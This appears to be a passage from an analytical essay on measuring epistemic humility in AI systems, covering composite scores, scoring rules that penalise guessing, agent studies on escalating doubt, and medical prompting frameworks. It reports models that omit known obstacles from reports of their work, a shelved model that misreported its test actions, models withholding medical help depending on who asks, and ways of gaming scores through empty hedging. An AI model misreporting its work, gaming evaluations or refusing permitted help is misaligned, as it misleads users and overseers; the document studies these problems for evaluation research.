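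These results supersede the older finding that even the best models have trouble abstaining, at least when the answer is missing from a passage. The finding that ability and restraint don't always go together still stands. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Astra come from the same developer, yet one almost never abstained on the Arctic questions and the other usually did.

### When one number is enough

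A composite score is harmless when one system beats another on every part, because any positive weights would rank them in the same order. The fourteen models in the EHQ study form 91 pairs. In 51 of them, one model scores higher on all three parts. In the other 40, each model scores higher on at least one part, so their order depends on the weights.

LLaMA 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 31B have nearly equal composites, 0.509 and 0.507, but Gemma is better at holding back and Maverick is far better calibrated. If the weight on calibration rose from 0.25 to 0.5, with the other two weights adjusted in proportion, Maverick would lead 0.54 to 0.42. If it fell to 0.1, Gemma would lead 0.56 to 0.49. Gemma makes fewer unqualified false statements, so someone who can't check any answers might prefer it. Maverick would be better for someone who can check a few, because its stated confidence is a better guide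 to how many of its answers are wrong.

Psychologists might hope that a test of internal consistency would warn them about cases like this, but here it doesn't. The three correlations between the EHQ's parts are 0.99, 0.42 and 0.33, with an average of 0.58. Cronbach's alpha is then

(3 × 0.58) / (1 + 2 × 0.58) ≈ 0.81

This is well above the usual standard of 0.7 because two of the three parts are nearly the same measure, even though the third is only weakly related to either.

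A composite is also reasonable when its weights reflect how bad each kind of error is in a particular use. A hospital might decide that one invented dose is as bad as twenty unnecessary referrals to a pharmacist, and weight the parts accordingly. Şenol and colleagues recommend setting weights this way for each use. But a law firm or a school would need different weights, so no single set can produce an EHQ that suits everybody. For general publication, it is better to report a profile, which lists the component scores side by side and gives separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions.

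The philosophical disagreement gives a further reason to keep the parts separate, because they fit different accounts:

- **Restraint** fits the ownership view best, since it records whether a system admits a limitation. But it is a count, like the number of questions a child passes to a helper, so it can't detect servility unless there are answerable questions too.
- **Avoidance of falsehood** fits the condition on assertion that the accuracy view needs to deal with the man who blusters. It also fits DeVilling's complaint about chatbots that state guesses as facts.
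- **Calibration** fits the accuracy view itself, with truth standing in for the support that Hazlett and Church have in mind. It needs a measure of resolution beside it, because of the trick of stating the same confidence every time.

None of the three fits the views that place humility in motives or in respect for other people. A philosopher who holds one of those views could accept every number in the EHQ study and still deny that the study measures humility. Someone who accepts the accuracy view would give calibration much more than a quarter of the weight. Choosing the composite's components and weights therefore means taking a side in the dispute about what humility is.

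*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes something closer to a profile than a single score. It calls for an open set of tests of "epistemic virtues" in AI systems, including calibration, clarity, precision and resistance to sycophancy, with regular public rankings of the main systems. The calibration test would use proper scoring rules on questions from many fields. The sycophancy test would change only the user's apparent opinion and measure how much the answer changed.

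The proposal would also penalise hedges that hide what a system is committed to. The EHQ counts every hedge as restraint, so a system could raise its score by adding "this may not be accurate" to everything it says. Under Forethought's proposal, the same habit should lower its marks for clarity. Testing virtues that conflict, such as restraint and clarity, makes it harder to score well by exaggerating one.

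Forethought also suggests changing the methods from time to time, because developers tend to train for whatever a test rewards. This would make the scores harder to game but harder to compare from year to year, so the organisers would probably have to keep some questions fixed and secret. They would also have to resist combining the scores into one, since a single public ranking is easiest to report. They could instead publish the scores separately and let readers choose the weights, so that a hospital and a school could each produce its own ranking from the same results.

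## Whether making systems humbler costs accuracy

Making a system humbler can lower its accuracy score, partly because of how accuracy is measured. Accuracy is usually the share of all questions that a system gets right, so a system that stops guessing loses the guesses that would have been correct.

Suppose a chatbot takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It assigns 95 per cent confidence to its answers on 60 questions and rates all four options as equally likely on the other 40. If it is well calibrated and guesses at those 40, it gets 57 + 10 = 67 right and 33 wrong. If it answers "I don't know" to them instead, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Its accuracy falls by ten points, although its knowledge is unchanged and it gives its user 30 fewer wrong answers.

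### Marking that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this arithmetic helps explain why models make things up. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Models make such errors after their initial training because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

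Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these dates. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use this scoring. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

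Their remedy is to change the marking and to state the new rule in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. With the threshold at 0.75, the chatbot in the example would score 67 − 33 × 3 = −32 by guessing and 57 − 3 × 3 = 48 by abstaining.

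Some national exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues want to build the rule into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They think a few extra hallucination tests would achieve little while dozens of better-known tests still rewarded guessing.

This argument about incentives comes without an experiment showing that models stop guessing when the marking changes. Incentives also can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Astra and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol face the same public rankings but abstained at very different rates on the Arctic questions.

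### Who should set the threshold

Ideally, the threshold would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. The hospital that considers one invented dose as bad as twenty unnecessary referrals should set t/(1 − t) to 20, so that its chatbot answers only when it is at least 95 per cent sure. For a pub quiz, the threshold can be zero. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold, or even a random one, as long as the instructions state it.

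The choice of threshold can change which system ranks first. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes uses the same rule with t = 0.5, and it ranks Gemini 4 Carbon (about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong) above Claude Fable 5.1 (68 and 22). If each system answered the same questions at every threshold, Fable would lead below about 0.35 and Carbon above it. Stating the threshold lets a system adjust which questions it answers, and one that adjusts well could score best at every threshold.

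Nobody has to choose a single value. Suppose we multiply all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and then average over every threshold from 0 to 1. A system with confidence p in an answer will give it at every threshold below p, and its average score is

½ × (y − (p − y)²)

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier penalty. Testing at every threshold therefore combines a reward for being right with the Brier score, and the system never has to state a percentage. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar check, which they call behavioural calibration: an evaluator compares a system's right and wrong answers across several thresholds to see whether it holds back when it should.

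The main weakness of this approach is that people who talk to chatbots don't state a threshold. A system could follow every threshold in a test and still guess freely in conversation, so evaluators should include questions that don't mention one. Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer to a question about Kalai's birthday.

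### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as web search. An agent can be uncertain at an early step and leave that uncertainty out of its final report. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) define epistemic humility in agents as the willingness to recognise uncertainty, act on it and communicate it. They test this in cases where the evidence conflicts with the model's prior beliefs or with other evidence.

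In controlled tests by Sun and colleagues, the agent gets a factual question and two passages that contradict each other. In the matched control, it gets the same question with two passages that agree on the right answer. Sun and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way from memory whether or not it saw a list of options.

The other tests come from three sets of difficult research tasks, called GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. A task counts as a conflict case if the model gives a wrong answer without tools and stands by it when asked again. The controls are tasks on which the model is right or has no firm belief. They are different questions from the conflict cases, so they may also differ in difficulty.

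A judge, GPT-5, reads each agent's work, and Sun and colleagues calculate three scores from its labels:

- **Identify** measures whether the agent noticed a specific conflict or gap before its final message. If P is the share of flagged cases that really are conflict cases, and R is the share of conflict cases that were flagged, the score is 2PR/(P + R).
- **Solve** is the share of flagged cases in which the agent then made a new tool call, never repeated a call exactly, and finished with an answer.
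- **Escalate** is the share of wrong answers in conflict cases whose final message admits the uncertainty.

Agents get Solve credit for trying, even if the attempt fails. Identify includes controls to penalise needless doubt, since an agent that sees conflicts everywhere will have a low P. This penalty is sometimes weak. For one agent, about three quarters of the BrowseComp tasks were conflict cases, so it would have scored 0.85 on Identify by flagging every task.

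Escalate doesn't use the controls, but its judge gives credit only if the final message names the disagreement or gives a specific alternative. "This may be wrong" gets no credit, whereas the Epistemic Honesty Quotient would count it as restraint.

Sun and colleagues tested five configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the steps. The configurations were Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B in ToolOrchestra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands (GPT-5.2 in one of the paper's tables), and two sizes of Qwen3.5 in Qwen-Agent.

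The judge's labels are usable but rough. Two other AI judges labelled the same material, and each pair of judges agreed on 86 to 93 per cent of the Identify and Escalate labels. Agreement would be high even by chance, because only 11 to 14 per cent of labels were positive. Two judges who each flagged one case in eight at random would agree 78 per cent of the time.

Three people also labelled 50 examples for each of the two scores. They agreed with one another on 76 per cent of the Identify examples and 85 per cent of the Escalate ones, and GPT-5 matched their majority label on 70 and 72 per cent. Sun and colleagues deliberately included difficult examples, so GPT-5 probably does better on the full set.

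### Fewer admissions from more accurate agents

Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy against each score for every combination of agent and dataset. On the fitted curve, the Escalate score falls from about 38 per cent where accuracy is lowest to under 10 per cent where it is highest. Solve falls similarly, and Identify shows no clear trend.

Claude Code on BrowseComp is the most striking case. It had the highest accuracy of the five, 55 per cent on the conflict cases, and an Identify score of 90 per cent, but it expressed no doubt in any of its wrong answers. To score 90, it must have detected at least 82 per cent of the conflicts, so it must have detected the conflict in more than half of the roughly 52 cases it got wrong. On the ownership view, it has the same fault as the reasoning models in AbstentionBench.

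The general trend is much weaker evidence. It rests on about twenty points from five configurations, and some of those points represent very few cases. Claude Code's Escalate score of 50 per cent on GAIA, for example, means one wrong answer out of two. The curve also gives more weight to points with more cases, and Nemotron supplied 940 of the 1,195 conflict cases on BrowseComp. This small model was rarely right on those tasks and often expressed doubt, so it strongly influences the low-accuracy end of the curve.

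Accuracy can't explain most of the differences in the controlled tests. Four configurations had nearly the same accuracy, between 3 and 6.5 per cent, yet their Escalate scores ranged from 3.3 to 68 per cent.

Escalate also tends to favour weaker agents, because it counts only wrong answers. For example, two agents might each meet 100 conflicts, notice 80, and admit every doubt they can't resolve. If the abler agent resolves 70, it gives 30 wrong answers and admits doubt in 10 of them, or 33 per cent. If the weaker agent resolves 10, it gives 90 wrong answers and admits doubt in 70 of them, or 78 per cent. The weaker agent scores more than twice as high, although both are equally open about their doubts.

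This can't account for Claude Code's zero on BrowseComp, since an agent that admitted all its unresolved doubts would have scored well above that. The answer format may be part of the explanation. Benchmarks like these usually ask for a short answer, and a final message containing only a name or a number counts as admitting nothing. Sun and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training and scoring give agents no credit for raising a concern. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument.

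Sun and colleagues also found that in runs that ended with a wrong answer, the right answer appeared most often in the first tenth of the steps. They take this as a sign that agents encounter conflicting information early and don't follow it up. But a right answer can appear in a page of search results without the agent recognising that it conflicts with what it believes.

### What one added instruction did

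Next, Sun and colleagues added a short passage to each agent's instructions. It told the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name any conflict, and to state any remaining doubt in its final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. These are some of the results for conflict cases:

| Configuration and tasks | Escalate before | Escalate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
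|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MoNaCo | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Smaller Qwen, MoNaCo | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 0% | 3.9% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5, GAIA | 0% | 17.4% | 51.0% | 53.1% |

The instruction clearly made some agents express doubt far more often, so they already had the ability to do so. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. Accuracy fell for most combinations of agent and dataset but rose slightly in the last two rows. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the changes were statistically significant. Judging by their published margins of error, GPT-5's fall of 6.9 points on MoNaCo is right at the usual threshold for significance.

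The agents weren't allowed to abstain, so lost guesses can't explain that fall. The instruction to look for conflicts may have led GPT-5 to abandon some right answers. Its accuracy on the MoNaCo controls fell even further, from 50.2 to 37.3 per cent, which would fit this explanation. However, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on the BrowseComp controls rose from 1.1 to 19 per cent with the same instruction. That change is so large that the two runs may have used different samples of questions, so comparisons between the controls need caution.

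Kalai's rule gives a rough way to judge whether the change was worthwhile for GPT-5 on MoNaCo, if we count an answer with a warning as an abstention. Before the change, about 30 per cent of answers were right and 69 per cent were wrong with no warning. Afterwards, 23 per cent were right and 30 per cent were wrong with no warning. If none of the right answers carried a warning, the new behaviour scores higher at any threshold above about 0.15. If right answers carried warnings as often as wrong ones did, it scores higher only at thresholds above about 0.35.

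In that second case, users couldn't rely on the warnings to judge which answers to trust. The warnings would improve the score only because the agent is wrong so often that it would do better to say less. We can't tell from the published scores which case is closer to the truth, because Escalate doesn't count warnings on right answers.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They didn't test the same model in different harnesses, so they can't tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the harness. They tested only one instruction and did no training. Their scores measure how agents handle conflicting evidence, but not whether they resist pressure from a user, turn down tasks they lack the tools for, or give calibrated estimates of quantities. The study therefore shows that admissions and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not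 that they must.

### When humility raises the score

In medicine, the humble response is often to ask for more information. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordoñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) proposes BODHI, a framework for medical AI that combines humility with curiosity. Humility here means acknowledging limits, quantifying uncertainty and deferring to people where appropriate, and curiosity means looking for missing information.

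Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026) turned the framework into a way of prompting existing models. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, the model first writes an analysis of the case, covering how uncertain it is, what information is missing, one or two questions to ask, and any warning signs. A grid then sets the model's stance based on its confidence and the case's complexity. A simple case with high confidence leads to "proceed and monitor", and a complex one with low confidence leads to a handover to a human expert. The model then writes its reply. BODHI also has an "Epistemic Virtue Score", but the main published results concern the quality of the replies and how often they hedge or ask questions.

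Arslan and colleagues tested two models on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations in which replies are marked against lists of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose from 2.5 to 19.1 per cent, and the share of its replies with clarifying questions rose from 7.8 to 97.3 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 0 to 73.5 per cent, but its score rose only from 0 to 2.2 per cent. Humility and performance increased together, presumably in part because replies earn marks for seeking missing information.

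The reported effect sizes are easy to misread. GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 16.6 points has an effect size of 11.56, when 0.8 already counts as large. Dividing the gain by the effect size gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Scores on individual cases must vary far more than that, so the 1.4 points is probably how much the average varied between the five runs. The effect size would therefore show that the gain is repeatable, not that it is large for a typical patient.

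The results also don't show that the questions were needed. All 200 cases were hard, and a model that asks something in 97 per cent of its replies may have learned to ask regardless of the case. Easy cases in which the patient has already supplied everything relevant would be a suitable control. *Computer Says*, an editorial on humility in medical AI by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, warns that overly cautious output can be as misleading as overconfidence when the evidence is nearly certain.

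The one visible drawback was that both models' communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points. According to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers consider this an appropriate trade-off for caution and suspect that the benchmark penalises behaviour that makes medical AI safer. They may be right, but their argument is awkward because they also rely on the benchmark as evidence of improvement. Doctors could settle the question by rating the replies without knowing which method produced them.

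### Obstacles left out of a report

An agent can also admit a problem without changing its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model hadn't accurately disclosed what it had done in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

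GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November, still had a milder problem of this kind. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

This sort of humility should reduce accuracy very little. An agent that reports a missing file, for example, doesn't have to give up a right answer, and its user can supply the file. Humility is more likely to make reports longer and interruptions more frequent. To limit the interruptions, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The model should stop to ask only if it is blocked, the scope of the task changes a lot, the user has a decision to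 make, or it is about to do something irreversible.

Instructions like these help only where somebody has added them, so a company that builds its own product on the same model will get the default behaviour unless it writes similar ones. Developers therefore have a reason to train humility into the model itself.

### Training on the score

Sun and colleagues recommend training agents on the steps of their work as well as on the final answer, and they have published their step-by-step judgments for this purpose. But training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, and some of that behaviour may have little to do with humility.

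Empty hedging is the easiest example to produce, and it would raise a system's Epistemic Honesty Quotient. The strict judge for Escalate gives it no credit, but that judge reads only the final message and can't check whether two sources disagreed. An agent could learn to write that one source gives 1969 and another gives 1971, regardless of what it had found. Since Escalate counts only wrong answers in conflict cases, this habit could bring the score to 100 per cent with no penalty for false alarms.

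To detect the habit, evaluators also need to count warnings on right answers and on the no-conflict controls. Suppose an agent attaches a warning to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones before training, and to 95 and 90 per cent after. Escalate has risen from 60 to 95 and the agent sounds humbler, but its warnings are now almost useless for telling wrong answers from right ones. d′, which measures how well the warnings separate the two, has fallen from z(0.6) − z(0.1) ≈ 1.5 to z(0.95) − z(0.9) ≈ 0.4.

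Over-refusal can be harder to spot. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses IatroBench, a benchmark that tests whether cautious models harm people by withholding medical help. Its most useful control keeps the clinical facts the same and changes only the professional status of the person asking, and the models' help changed with that status. A model that can answer a doctor evidently has the information, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its refusal to tell a patient the same thing. There may be other reasons to refuse, but the model should give them instead of appearing not to know.

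On the same benchmark, a standard AI judge found no harm in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful because of what they left out. Agreement between the judge and the physician was 0.045, hardly better than chance. If a developer used that judge to reward a model during training, the model could withhold more and more information without lowering its score.

A model's average score can also rise while its answers to some questions get much worse. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers trained it to include points that its HealthBench answers had been missing. One round of training raised its score from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent on one set of questions and from 22.2 to 33.2 per cent on a harder set. But on the questions where the model got worse, its score fell by 25 points in the first set and 51 in the harder one, so the developers undid the round.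 They then removed boilerplate from the training examples, improved them and shortened the training, and the next attempt scored 63.4 and 37.2 per cent. A developer who trains a model to be humbler should also check the questions on which it got worse, especially easy ones that it used to answer.

Kalai's rule would be harder to exploit as a training target than a count of hedges or admissions. A system that always declines scores 0, and one that always guesses loses points for its errors. To do better than both, a system has to answer more questions correctly or get better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be right. But lenient marking would create a loophole. Suppose a model writes "I don't know, but perhaps 12 October." If markers count this as a right answer when the date is correct and as an abstention when it isn't, the model can guess without risking a penalty. Markers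 have to decide whether the reply is an answer or an abstention before they look at the answer key.

The rule also needs an answer key, which most of an agent's report on its own work lacks. Evaluators can create one by planting an obstacle. They could delete a file the agent needs, check whether its report mentions the loss, and then run the same task with the file in place. An agent that has learned to be open about its limits should report the missing file only in the first run, while one that has only learned to sound humble might report missing files in both.
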